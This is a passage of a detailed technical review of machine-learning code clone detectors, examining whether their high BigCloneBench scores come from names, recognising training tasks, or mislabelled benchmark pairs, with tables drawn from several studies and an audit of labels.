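On BigCloneBench, the linear model scores the same as ASTNN. The test pairs come from methods kept out of training, so the model can't have done this by memorising particular methods. But the same ten functionalities appear in both the training and test sets, so the model could have learned the vocabulary of each.

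A score of 0.93 on BigCloneBench is therefore no evidence that a detector uses the code's structure, let alone its behaviour. But ASTNN doesn't necessarily use the same shortcut as the linear model, since two detectors can reach the same score in different ways.

Yu and colleagues say the linear model fails on OJClone, which seems too harsh. Its F1 of 0.70 is far above the 0.13 baseline of always answering yes, so even student programs with similar variable names contain many clues in their words and statement types. ASTNN and TBCCD still do much better, and a set of labels can't explain the difference. The researchers also tried a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, on the joined text of the two fragments. It scored 0.75 on BigCloneBench but 0.11 on OJClone, slightly below the baseline.

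### Training with names and testing without them

For a more direct test, Yu and colleagues made a second version of the benchmark, AbsBigCloneBench. They replaced the names of types, variables and the method itself with placeholders. They kept operators, basic types and calls to library methods, which they considered essential to what the code does. The average overlap between tasks rose from 0.038 to 0.484. They then trained each detector on one version and tested it on both:

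| Detector | Names in both | Placeholders in both | Trained on names, tested on placeholders | Trained on placeholders, tested on names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTNN | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| TBCCD | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| FA-AST | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Linear model | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Every detector trained on real names does much worse when placeholders replace them. ASTNN misses 6 percent of the clones in the original code and 37 percent in the version with placeholders. The methods still behave the same way and the tasks are the same, so unseen functionalities can't explain the drop. Attacks that rename variables in the test code have a similar effect on other trained detectors, including CodeBERT.

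The unfamiliarity of the placeholders is unlikely to explain the loss of 0.27 on its own. A network can do worse on any input unlike its training data, whether or not it relied on names. But real names are also unfamiliar to a network trained on placeholders, and ASTNN, TBCCD and FA-AST lose only about 0.02 when trained on placeholders and tested on real names. The comparison isn't perfectly symmetrical, because the same few placeholders recur in every method while real names vary.

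The "Placeholders in both" column is the best evidence against the crudest form of this view. The stronger networks do nearly as well when trained without names. TBCCD loses 0.01 and FA-AST loses nothing. ASTNN's published F1 is also unchanged, but its published precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.82 would give an F1 of 0.88, so one of those figures must be wrong and ASTNN may have lost 0.05. Even 0.88 is well above the linear model's 0.83. These networks can learn other features that predict the labels. Real names in the training data make those features less necessary, and the cross-test suggests that the networks then don't learn them well enough to perform well without names.

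Yu and colleagues concede that clones in real projects often have similar names, so a benchmark that uses placeholder names may be harder than detecting clones in practice. Ignoring names would discard useful evidence, but a detector trained on ten tasks has learned what the names mean only for those tasks.

### How much depends on library calls

The linear model still scores 0.83 after the names are replaced with placeholders. The placeholders are much the same in every task, so most of its success must come from the library calls and other labels that remain. The new overlap figure of 0.484 obscures this, because the names that different tasks now share are probably mostly placeholders. Yu and colleagues propose that a crude model like this should do poorly on a sound benchmark. Their own dataset is an improvement by that standard but doesn't fully meet it.

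Whether using library calls is a shortcut is debatable. A method that updates a database calls "executeUpdate", then "commit" if the update succeeds and "rollback" if it fails. Those calls make up most of the job, and a programmer looking for such methods would search for them too. But a method that commits after a failure and rolls back after a success contains the same calls and is badly wrong. The calls are good evidence of what a method is about, but they don't reliably show what it does. BigCloneBench's labels depend mostly on what a method is about, so training a detector on them does little to make it learn what methods do.

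Bubble sort, by contrast, needs no special library, and the most common names in the bubble sort methods include "i", "length", "j" and "temp". Once the variable names are removed, a detector has to recognise these methods largely from how their loops, comparisons and assignments are arranged.

Yu and colleagues also tried a harsher version that removes every leaf of the syntax tree, including names, library calls and fixed values, and leaves little but the grammar. After retraining, ASTNN scored 0.73, TBCCD 0.66 and FA-AST 0.77. The linear model's published score was 0.44, although its precision and recall give only 0.31. The stronger networks scored far above the always-yes baseline of 0.24, so the arrangement of statements alone is quite informative on familiar tasks. But the researchers say that removing the leaves destroys so much of a method's meaning that the clone labels may no longer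 fit. The networks' losses of 0.19 to 0.29 therefore can't be attributed to names and library calls alone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a milder test in *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* They replaced variable names, method names, the names of called methods, or all three in BigCloneBench, then retrained GraphCodeBERT on the altered versions. The replacements were either random strings or real names in the wrong places, so that a sorting function might be called "aes_encryption".

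| Names replaced | F1 with random strings | F1 with shuffled names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Variables | 0.926 | 0.925 |
| The method's own name | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Called methods | 0.947 | 0.937 |
| All three | 0.868 | 0.848 |

Replacing one kind of name makes little difference. Replacing all three lowers the score by 0.08 with random strings and by 0.10 with shuffled names, more than twice the sum of the losses from replacing each kind alone. This is probably because the clues are redundant. If the variable names no longer identify the task, the method's name or the calls still do, and the retrained network can use those instead. An experiment that removes only one kind of name will therefore underestimate how much a detector depends on names.

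These names also leave much of an F1 of 0.85 to 0.87 unexplained. Some of the rest may still come from vocabulary, since Wang and colleagues' worked example keeps type names and standard library calls unchanged.

Names matter much more when the task is to find code from a description in ordinary language. In the same study, replacing all three kinds of name cut GraphCodeBERT's score on Java code search from 70 to 17 percent. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark of C and C++ code, reports the same weakness in newer search models. All the models tested did much worse when the identifiers were made meaningless. Clone detection compares code with code, so these results may not apply to it.

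### A detector that never receives a name

Toma, a detector presented in *Machine Learning is All You Need* (Feng, Suo and colleagues, 2024), uses even less of the code than the linear model does. It replaces every token with one of 15 types, so "private" becomes "modifier", "num" becomes "identifier", and a library call becomes the same few types as any other call. Toma then compares the two sequences of types in six ways. Two measures count shared elements, two count the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, and two are based on matching elements in roughly the same positions. A random forest uses only those six numbers to decide whether the pair is a clone.

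Toma reaches an F1 of 0.90 on a nearly balanced sample from BigCloneBench, where always answering yes would give about 0.66. The best of the six measures with a simple cut-off reaches only 0.735, so most of the improvement over the baseline comes from training. When Feng and colleagues replaced the token types with the tokens themselves, F1 fell by about one point. On an ordinary processor, Toma classified a million pairs in 22 seconds, while ASTNN took 4,851 seconds.

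The overall score flatters Toma, because only 41 percent of the clones in this sample belong to the category with less than 50 percent similarity. In the version of BigCloneBench that Yu and colleagues used, that category makes up 98 percent of the clone pairs. The scores by clone type are more informative:

| Clone type | Toma | ASTNN |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Type 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
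| Type 3, 70% similar or more | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Type 3, 50 to 70% similar | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Type 4, under 50% similar | 0.77 | 0.92 |

Toma finds surface clones about as well as ASTNN, but it is clearly worse at finding semantic clones, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, and misses 30 percent of them. ASTNN's advantage on semantic clones must come from something that Toma discards, which could be names, library calls or the structure of the syntax tree.

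Toma can't be evidence that detectors match names, since it has none to match. It supports a broader claim, that simple features with little connection to behaviour go a long way on BigCloneBench. This success doesn't extend to other benchmarks. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, evaluated Toma, ASTNN and CodeBERT on three benchmarks, with training data from each:

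| Detector | BigCloneBench | Google Code Jam | OJClone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toma | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| ASTNN | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| CodeBERT | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The linear model and Toma use different features, but both come close to the neural networks on BigCloneBench and fall well behind them on OJClone. On contest and student programs, ASTNN and CodeBERT must be using information that the linear model's set of labels and Toma's six similarity scores don't contain. A network seems to use structure only when its training data can't be classified without it.

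### Where names are not enough to explain the fall

If reliance on names were the only problem, a detector trained on data where names are poor clues should do well on new tasks. OJClone is close to such a dataset, since its problems share most of their common names and the linear model trails TBCCD on it by 0.29.

Yet TBCCD lost most of its F1 on OJClone problems that it had not been trained on. Unfamiliar names were part of the reason, since the variant that can represent them did better, but even that variant's F1 was more than 0.4 below the score on familiar problems. The structure that TBCCD had learned from the first 15 problems was of limited use on the next 15. A network can apparently learn the typical shape of a solution to a particular problem much as it can learn the vocabulary, but it cannot use either to determine whether two solutions to a new problem do the same thing.

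## The view that models recognise the tasks they were trained on

TBCCD's failure on new OJClone problems makes sense if the network learned to recognise problems instead of comparing programs. Two OJClone programs count as clones if they solve the same problem. With only 15 problems in the training data, a network can classify each program by the problem it solves and label a pair as clones when the problems match. It would get the training labels right without testing whether the programs behave alike.

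Liu and colleagues think models probably do recognise the tasks they were trained on. They call this "program classification, rather than clone detection", and point out that OJClone began as a dataset for classifying programs. The usual way of splitting data can't reveal the problem, because it keeps the same program from appearing in both the training set and the test set but lets the same tasks appear in both. When Yu and colleagues first tested TBCCD this way, the training set held about 400 other solutions to the task that each test program solved.

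This view is compatible with the one about names, because a network could sort programs by task using names, library calls and the shape of the code.

### Sorting programs into 15 tasks

A neural detector could recognise tasks without an explicit list of them by giving all the programs for one task nearly the same embedding and keeping different tasks far apart. The resulting scores can be estimated by treating the detector as a sorter that puts a share a = 0.98 of programs under the right one of 15 tasks and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other 14. That accuracy is realistic, since ASTNN classified 98.2 percent of test programs correctly across all 104 OJClone problems.

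Two programs for the same task end up together if the sorter gets both right or makes the same mistake twice:

a² + (1 − a)²/14 ≈ 0.960

Two programs for different tasks end up together mostly when the sorter gets one right and mistakes the other for the same task:

2a(1 − a)/14 + 13((1 − a)/14)² ≈ 0.0028

If each task has the same number of programs, about one random pair in 15 is a clone pair, or 1,000 out of 15,000. The sorter flags 960 of these clones and 40 of the 14,000 non-clones, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.96, and it looks like an excellent clone detector.

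A detector that sorts programs into the 15 tasks it was trained on must also put programs for a sixteenth task, such as reversing a string, under one of those 15. If it spreads them evenly, two of them land under the same task, and are flagged as clones, one time in 15. Two unrelated programs would be flagged just as often, so the detector does no better than chance. If it instead puts them all under one similar task, such as testing whether a string is a palindrome, it correctly flags every pair of string-reversing programs, but it also flags every pairing of a string-reversing program with a palindrome test.

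A real sorter would probably fall in between. Suppose a test set has 15 new tasks, and each resembles one known task, picked at random. The sorter assigns 73 percent of a new task's programs to the known task it resembles and spreads the rest evenly over the other 14. It flags 0.73² + 0.27²/14, or 54 percent, of the clones, and one in 15 of the non-clones, which gives an F1 of 0.44.

A detector that always answers yes would score only 0.125 on these pairs, so one that can only sort programs into the tasks it was trained on can easily beat that baseline on new tasks.

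### Seven groups of tasks

Liu and colleagues divided the 104 OJClone problems into seven groups, six with 15 problems and one with 14. From each group they drew 30,000 pairs for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. They trained a detector on each group and tested it on every group, for a total of 49 experiments. The training and test programs solve the same problems in seven of these experiments and have no problem in common in the other 42.

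These are the F1 scores for ASTNN:

| Trained on | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 | G5 | G6 | G7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | **0.96** | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| G2 | 0.32 | **0.91** | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| G3 | 0.40 | 0.36 | **0.98** | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| G4 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.54 | **0.96** | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| G5 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.48 | **0.98** | 0.43 | 0.42 |
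| G6 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.47 | **0.97** | 0.44 |
| G7 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 | **0.99** |

On average, ASTNN's score falls from 0.96 on familiar tasks to 0.42 on new ones, and the score of the TBCCD version that builds names from their letters falls from 0.96 to 0.48. The lowest score on familiar tasks is 0.91, and the highest on new tasks is 0.61.

An unlucky choice of problems can't explain this, because the fall appears in every row and every column. A badly set threshold is also a less likely cause here than in the 2019 tests of TBCCD, which reused the threshold from the training problems. Liu and colleagues validated each model on labelled pairs from the same group they tested it on, which if anything helped the detectors.

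They summarise each grid by dividing the average F1 on new tasks by the average on familiar ones, which gives 0.44 for ASTNN and 0.50 for TBCCD. They treat any ratio above 0 as a sign of generalisation, but a detector that always answered yes would get about 0.13. Both detectors are well above that, so some of what they learned does carry over to new tasks. It need not be an ability to compare programs, since the imaginary sorter does equally well.

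### More tasks in the training data

If a detector sorts code by task because it has few tasks to learn, training it on more tasks might force it to learn something more general. Liu and colleagues tested this by combining groups of tasks, training a detector on up to 89 tasks and then testing it on a group it had not seen. They kept the number of training pairs at 30,000 and the share of clones at one in 15, so any improvement comes from the variety of tasks and not from extra data.

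The last column below is the F1 of the imaginary sorter with K known tasks. If r is the share of clones it flags, its F1 is 2r / (r + 1 + 14/K).

| Tasks in training | ASTNN | TBCCD | Imaginary sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 45 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 75 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 89 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

(ASTNN starts at 0.44 here and not 0.42 because the first row uses one training group for each test group, not the average over six.)

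About 80 percent of ASTNN's improvement comes by 45 tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that variety helps but is "not a silver bullet".

The sorter's scores follow ASTNN's closely. The 73 percent figure makes its score match ASTNN's at 15 tasks, and the formula gives the other five scores. The sorter improves only because it has more known tasks to sort programs into, so it puts two unrelated new tasks in the same place less often. It doesn't get better at keeping the programs for one new task together, and its F1 could not exceed 0.70 with any number of known tasks. Some of the agreement must be luck, since the 73 percent is unlikely to stay constant as known tasks are added. Still, a score that rises with more training tasks is weaker evidence of a general ability than it seems.

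The precision and recall that Yu and colleagues published for TBCCD allow a sharper test of this view. If a detector sorts programs into 15 groups and flags the pairs that share a group, it must flag at least one pair in 15, however it divides the programs. Clones also make up about one pair in 15 of the test sets, so the detector flags at least as many pairs as there are clones, and its recall can't be lower than its precision.

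With ordinary word representations, TBCCD passes this test in all six batches of new problems. On problems 16 to 30, for example, its recall is 0.42 and its precision is 0.17. The letter-based version fails the test in four of the six batches. On problems 76 to 90, its recall is 0.44 and its precision is 0.61, so it flags too few pairs to be sorting every program into one of 15 groups.

The network might still sort programs by task in a looser way. It might leave a program unsorted if it resembles none of the training tasks, or its embedding might record how much a new program resembles each of several training tasks. Comparing two such records is already a rough way of comparing programs, so sorting and comparing are not sharply distinct. A detector that works this way would be limited mainly by how well its training tasks cover the new ones.

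Further evidence comes from CCLearner, which can't sort code by task because its network receives only similarity scores for each pair. In tests by Choi and colleagues, it separated clones from non-clones better, as one would expect if the ability to sort by task interferes with learning to compare. But CCLearner also did badly on rewritten code, so removing the ability to sort isn't enough to produce a good detector of semantic clones.

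### Unknown words and matching parts

Liu and colleagues also looked for causes inside the detectors. ASTNN's vocabulary contains only the 3,000 most common words in its training data, and it replaces all others with a single marker. On new tasks, it replaces 13.7 percent of words. When the researchers kept only the 40 percent of programs with the fewest unknown words for each problem, that rate fell to 9.4 percent and ASTNN's average F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.51. Programs with few unusual words may also be simpler or more conventional, so vocabulary may not explain the whole gain.

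TBCCD avoids unknown words by representing each word as a sum of numbers for its letters, with earlier letters counting for more. In "sum", the s has a weight of 1, the u 2/3 and the m 1/3. Names with similar spellings get similar representations. When Liu and colleagues removed this feature, TBCCD's F1 on new tasks fell from 0.48 to 0.31, but adding it to ASTNN brought no improvement. They suspect ASTNN depends more on the meanings of whole words, which letters convey badly.

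Unknown words clearly make new tasks harder, but ASTNN still scores far below 0.96 on the programs with the fewest, and TBCCD has no unknown words.

The most direct attempt to make a detector compare programs failed. ASTNN normally condenses each program into one embedding before comparing them. Liu and colleagues added a component, borrowed from work on comparing sentences, that matches each statement in one program with the most similar statements in the other. With this component, the average F1 on new tasks went from 0.42 to 0.41.

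Matching statements may help little because equivalent programs have no matching statements, because unknown words spoil the matches, or because a component designed for sentences suits code badly. The view that models recognise their training tasks offers another reason. A network that can already bring its training loss close to zero by recognising 15 tasks gains little from matching statements, even if it is able to.

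### Labelling pairs from the new tasks

Since neither change closed the gap, Liu and colleagues turned to a method for adapting a detector to new tasks with as few labels as possible. It works in rounds:

1. Train ASTNN on labelled pairs from the old tasks.
2. Run it on unlabelled pairs from the new tasks and pick those it is least sure about, where its estimated probability of a clone is closest to one half.
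3. Have people label these pairs and add them to the training data.
4. Train the network again from scratch, and return to step 2.

In a simulation that used existing labels, a detector trained on G1 needed about 3,600 labelled pairs from G3 to do as well on G3 as one trained on 30,000, a reduction of 88 percent. Randomly chosen pairs worked significantly worse.

The saving leaves out the 10,000 labelled pairs from G3 used for validation. Counting those on both sides, the method needs 13,600 labels instead of 40,000, which is 66 percent fewer. It reduces the number of labels needed to train the detector on a new task, but doesn't make the detector any better at tasks for which nobody has labelled anything.

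Khajezade, Fard and Shehata (2022), in *Evaluating Few-Shot and Contrastive Learning Methods for Code Clone Detection*, tried using far fewer labels. They trained detectors, including CodeBERT and TBCCD, on 15 problems from Project CodeNet, gave them 15 labelled examples from the new material, and tested them on new problems. Performance fell by about 50 percent for Java but only about 20 percent for C++ and Ruby. The number of training problems was the same for each language, so it can't be the only factor in how far performance falls.

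Meta-learning then raised F1 by 13 percent for Java and 24 percent for C++ and Ruby. It trains a network on many small practice tasks to find starting weights that adapt well to a few examples.

### New methods and new tasks in BigCloneBench

OJClone consists of short student programs, so repeating the test on BigCloneBench's open-source Java code is a useful check. BigCloneBench covers 43 functionalities, but most contribute few clone pairs, so a detector effectively has fewer tasks to learn. Liu and colleagues note that copying a file accounts for 54 percent of the pairs, and the ten largest functionalities for 92 percent.

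In *Learning-based Recursive Aggregation of Abstract Syntax Trees for Code Clone Detection*, Büch and Andrzejak (2019) limited this imbalance by taking at most 20 methods from each of 33 functionalities. They trained a network, which takes syntax trees as input, on 21 functionalities, validated it on six and tested it on the remaining six. They repeated this with three different divisions of the functionalities.

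They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen clone pair gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen non-clone pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.993 when they split the pairs at random, so that training and test pairs came from the same tasks, and 0.845 when the test tasks were new.

Most of the 0.845 AUC on new tasks doesn't come from learning to detect clones. Büch and Andrzejak also tried a much simpler approach that used no clone labels. A program had learned from unlabelled code to represent each node of the syntax tree as a set of numbers, and they averaged these numbers over the whole method. Comparing the averages gave an AUC of 0.807 on the same new tasks, and in one of the three divisions it beat the trained network by 0.784 to 0.764. So labelled pairs from 21 tasks taught the network very little that was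 useful for the other six, though they were enough for near-perfect results on the 21 tasks themselves.

Their random split lets the same method appear in both training and test pairs, so the fall from 0.993 combines the effects of new methods and new tasks. Sonnekalb and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They fine-tuned CodeBERT on the version of BigCloneBench in CodeXGLUE, a popular collection of tests for code models. That version has 9,126 methods, while the full benchmark has 73,319. They built two test sets from the rest of the benchmark, one excluding every pair with a method from the training or validation data, and the other excluding every pair from a functionality that they found in that data.

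| Test pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE test set | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| New methods | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| New tasks | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

CodeBERT misses nearly half of the clones among new methods and two thirds of those from new tasks. Its precision of 0.98 is weak evidence that it can tell clones from non-clones, because about 97 percent of the labelled pairs in the full benchmark are clones. If the two test sets have a similar share, flagging pairs at random would give a precision of 0.97, and labelling every pair a clone would give an F1 of 0.98. On new tasks, CodeBERT would then be flagging 33 percent of the clones and about 23 percent of the non-clones. The 23 percent is rough because a small change in the share of clones would change it a lot.

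The new-methods set covers the whole benchmark, so it includes tasks that CodeBERT never trained on. CodeBERT's recall on new methods for familiar tasks must therefore be higher than 0.52, though the published figures don't show how much higher. This weakens an apparent objection to the sorting view, which is that a detector that recognises tasks should recognise new methods for the same tasks, yet new methods seem to account for more of the fall in recall than new tasks do.

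The new-tasks set may also contain some tasks from the training data, because CodeXGLUE doesn't include the functionality of each pair and Sonnekalb and colleagues could recover it for only about 60 percent of pairs. If it does, CodeBERT's true recall on new tasks could be even lower than 0.33.

A detector also doesn't need sorting to score well overall on BigCloneBench, since Toma does so with similarity measures alone. The sorting view is more useful for explaining why networks do so well on the benchmark's semantic clones, where Toma scores well below ASTNN.

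### Whether users need detectors for new tasks

A detector that recognises only familiar tasks can still be useful, for example to a company that wants to find every hand-written method for copying a file and replace it with a library call. Kitsios and colleagues measured drops in performance of up to 48 percent outside the training tasks, but they accept that detecting clones of familiar tasks is meaningful.

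However, a plain classifier would be a better tool for recognising tasks, because it processes each method once and labels it with a task, without comparing pairs. Recognising the task also doesn't help with some common uses of clone detection. Students in a class all submit solutions to the same exercise, so a plagiarism checker that worked this way would flag every pair.

Kitsios and colleagues argue that most clones in real software perform tasks that detectors were not trained on. They reason that because clones are so common, there must be either many clones of a few tasks or clones of many tasks. They cite Gabel and Su's finding that blocks of code longer than seven lines are mostly unique, and assume that code worth reusing is usually at least about that long. They conclude that real systems contain clones of many different tasks, while the usual training sets cover between 10 and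 104 tasks.

The conclusion is very plausible, but it doesn't follow from the argument, because unique text doesn't imply a unique task. Two blocks with different text can do the same job, as semantic clones do. Sampling random methods from real projects and counting how many carry out a task in the training data would give a better estimate. Even without that count, 43 functionalities are obviously few for the 25,000 projects from which BigCloneBench draws its code.

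They also searched the literature for practical applications and found three, all involving tasks that nobody could list in advance. One is the search for copies of vulnerable code at Microsoft. Another looked through 13,000 Java projects for frequently cloned code worth turning into libraries and found 56 candidates, including a routine for sorting a table. The third checked new code for clones before it entered a telecommunications system.

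At least two of the three used tools for surface clones. They show that people need to find copies of unfamiliar code, which tools such as NiCad can already do without training on any task. There is less evidence that people need to find semantic clones of unfamiliar code, though the Microsoft developers said they intended to look for those next.

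## The view that wrong labels produced the high scores

Sorting programs by task works well on BigCloneBench because its labels depend on tasks. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2022), in *BigCloneBench Considered Harmful for Machine Learning*, go further and argue that most of its semantic clone pairs are not clones at all. They judged 86 percent of these pairs in a sample from one task to be mislabeled, and called on researchers to stop using the labels to train detectors. In their longer study of all 43 tasks, they put the figure at about 94 percent.

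If this view is right, an F1 of 0.94 on BigCloneBench measures how well a detector predicts something other than whether two pieces of code are clones. Part of the drop in scores on other datasets would then come from a change in what counts as a clone.

Wrong labels don't usually raise scores. If someone had labelled pairs at random, no detector could predict the labels of methods it had never seen, and test scores would be poor. Wrong labels can therefore explain the high scores only if the errors follow a pattern that a network can learn, and the way the benchmark's creators made the pairs produces such a pattern.

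### How eight million pairs got their labels

Svajlenko, Islam and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a Big Data Curated Benchmark of Inter-Project Code Clones*, describe the first version, which covered ten tasks. For bubble sort, they worked as follows:

1. They wrote a one-line specification, "implement bubble sort for a linear data structure", and collected 14 sample implementations, later called exemplars.
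2. They searched 24 million Java methods for a telltale pattern. Bubble sort needs no particular library, so they looked for the step that swaps neighbouring elements, whatever the variable names. This turned up 551 methods.
3. A judge read each of the 551 methods, accepted 163 as bubble sorts and rejected 388.
4. They counted every pair of methods drawn from the exemplars and the accepted methods as a clone pair.
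5. They counted every pairing of an exemplar with a rejected method as a non-clone pair.

With s exemplars, p accepted methods and q rejected methods, the numbers of pairs are

clone pairs = (s + p)(s + p − 1)/2

non-clone pairs = s × q

For bubble sort that gives 177 × 176/2 = 15,576 clone pairs and 14 × 388 = 5,432 non-clone pairs.

The judges looked at individual methods, and nobody looked at the clone pairs. They spent 216 hours on about 60,000 methods, or 13 seconds each. Judging the six million clone pairs in the first version at that speed would have taken more than 22,000 hours. Later descriptions are easy to misread on this point. For example, *Evaluating Clone Detection Tools with BigCloneBench* (Svajlenko and Roy, 2015) calls the expanded version "a collection of eight million validated clones".

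Judging methods one at a time was not enough, because the judges could accept methods that did more than the task. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul quote the judges' instructions: "True positives may exceed the specification by performing additional related or unrelated tasks."

For example, one specification is "copies a file", and one of its exemplars is three lines long, with a single call to a library method that does the copying. The judges also accepted a method that uploads a file to an FTP server, since uploading is a kind of copying. Under the pairing rule, the upload method and the three-line exemplar are clones, as are any two long methods that each copy a file as part of a larger task.

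The judges also made mistakes. They labeled two methods as transposing a matrix, but one computes distances between points and the other generates a random graph. In the full benchmark, 88 percent of the methods had only one judge. Among methods with several judges, the judges disagreed on 14.5 percent.

### Few non-clones, and one dominant task

The number of clone pairs for a task grows with the square of the number of accepted methods, so copying a file dominates the clone pairs even though it has only about 20 percent of the accepted methods. The 22 smallest tasks together contribute less than 1 percent of the pairs. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul calculate that a detector that recognised only file copying would find about 55 percent of the semantic clones.

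Non-clone pairs are much scarcer than clone pairs because each one needs an exemplar. The released version has 279,032 non-clone pairs and 8.6 million clone pairs. File copying accounts for 70 percent of the non-clone pairs, and each of those pairs includes one of the same six exemplars.

The creators had a good reason to pair rejected methods only with exemplars. An exemplar does only its task, so a method that doesn't do that task should have nothing in common with it. An accepted method may also do other things, and a rejected method might do one of them too. The creators didn't apply the same caution to the clone pairs, where it would have helped because two accepted methods may have only the task in common.

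This design also leaves a shortcut. Every original non-clone pair contains an exemplar, but only 0.5 percent of the clone pairs do. A network could learn to recognise the hundred or so exemplars and label a pair a non-clone whenever one appears. On the released pairs, that rule has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.995, and balancing the sample doesn't remove the shortcut.

ASTNN may have been able to use this shortcut, because Zhang and colleagues report a share of clones close to that of the original pairs. Its precision on Type-4 clones was 0.998, about what the shortcut would give. But its recall was only 0.88, so it can't have relied on the exemplars alone.

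Many later researchers trained on versions with extra non-clones. Yu, Lam and colleagues made one for TBCCD that treats any two methods from different tasks as a non-clone pair. This removes the exemplar shortcut but makes sorting by task an even better strategy. It also assumes that each method belongs to only one task, but 209 methods in the full benchmark belong to more than one, including 19 that count as both copying a directory and copying a file.

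### An audit of 406 pairs

To find out how many semantic clone labels are wrong, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul drew a random sample from the pairs with less than 50 percent textual similarity, leaving out the rare pairs that contain an exemplar. They sampled each task in proportion to its number of pairs and added one pair for each of 20 tasks too small to receive any, for a total of 406 pairs.

Both researchers read the two methods in every pair and independently judged whether the methods "achieve the same result or perform the same task". They required the shared task to be the main purpose of both methods. They disagreed on 42 pairs, which they discussed until they agreed.

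| Task | Pairs | Initial disagreements | Judged to be clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a file | 211 | 1 | 10 |
| Zip files | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Compute a secure hash | 37 | 22 | 9 |
| Download from the web | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| The other 39 tasks | 96 | 10 | 8 |
| All | 406 | 42 | 27 |

They judged 379 of the 406 pairs, or 93.3 percent, not to be clones. Weighting each task by its true share of the pairs gives 93.9 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 91.5 to 96.2.

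Their initial agreement looks high at 89.7 percent, but two people who both say no nearly every time will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 80.2 percent, so kappa is about 0.48, which researchers usually call moderate. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer dominates, so Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul prefer another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which comes to 0.87.

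The raw counts are clearer than either coefficient. The two researchers initially agreed that most of the pairs were not clones, but of the 65 pairs that at least one of them called clones, they agreed on only 23. More than half of the disagreements concerned secure hashes. They disagreed on only one of the 211 file-copying pairs, which make up half the sample.

The main result survives these disagreements. If all 42 disputed pairs count as clones, the weighted share of wrong labels is still 84.4 percent.

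### Checking the audit with language models

The two people who designed the audit also did the judging and had already published a critique of the benchmark, so an outside check would be valuable. For this they used GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI. The prompt included both methods and the definition of functional similarity, but not the task, the benchmark's label, their own verdict or the rule about main purposes. They ran it five times and took the majority answer.

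GPT-4o called 385 of the 406 pairs dissimilar and agreed with the researchers on 394, or 97 percent. A program that always answered "not similar" would have agreed with them on 93 percent, so GPT-4o's figure is less impressive than it sounds. Of the 30 pairs that the researchers or GPT-4o called similar, both called 18 similar.

GPT-4o rejected 95 percent of the pairs even without the rule about main purposes, so that rule alone doesn't seem to explain the high rejection rate. However, the phrase "perform the same task" can itself lead a reader to compare whole methods.

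The researchers reconsidered the 12 disagreements after reading GPT-4o's explanations and changed two verdicts. One concerned a palindrome test with a logical error that they had both missed. The changes raised the weighted estimate from 93.9 to 94.1 percent. The researchers don't treat the second figure as independent confirmation, because they had already seen the model's reasoning.

They also ran seven embedding models on the benchmark without training them on its labels. The models' similarity scores separated clone pairs from non-clone pairs with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.81 on a balanced version of BigCloneBench, and 0.94 to 1.00 on six other datasets, mostly contest programs and exercises.

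This difference probably comes mainly from the clone pairs, though harder non-clones could contribute. A keyword search based on the exemplars' own features found BigCloneBench's rejected methods, so they are harder to tell apart from the clones than solutions to different contest problems are from each other. But in the version made for TBCCD, most non-clones come from different tasks and should also be easy to tell apart, and the AUC was still only 0.77 to 0.81.

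### How strict the auditors were

The creators asked whether a method contained a task, while the auditors asked whether two methods had the same main purpose. A pair can pass the first test and fail the second without anybody having made a mistake. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul accept that what should count as a clone depends on the use, and that someone might want to find methods containing a given operation. They reply that the creators defined Type-4 clones as dissimilar code that implements "the same functionality", which is a different criterion.

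Their own line between clones and non-clones isn't entirely consistent. They rejected a pair in which both methods create zip archives as a main purpose, but one archives the files in a directory and the other packages a single file in a particular format. Yet they accepted pairs of secure-hash methods that used different algorithms or encodings. Swapping one hash algorithm for another would break any program that compares the result with stored hashes, so a programmer might well find the two zip methods more alike than the two hash methods. If clones had to behave identically, some of the 27 confirmed clones would fail, and even more of the labels would be wrong.

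Applying the benchmark's own, looser rule is a fairer test. Both auditors found that 219 of the 779 different methods in the sample don't do the specified task, even as a minor part. Of these, 200 come from file copying.

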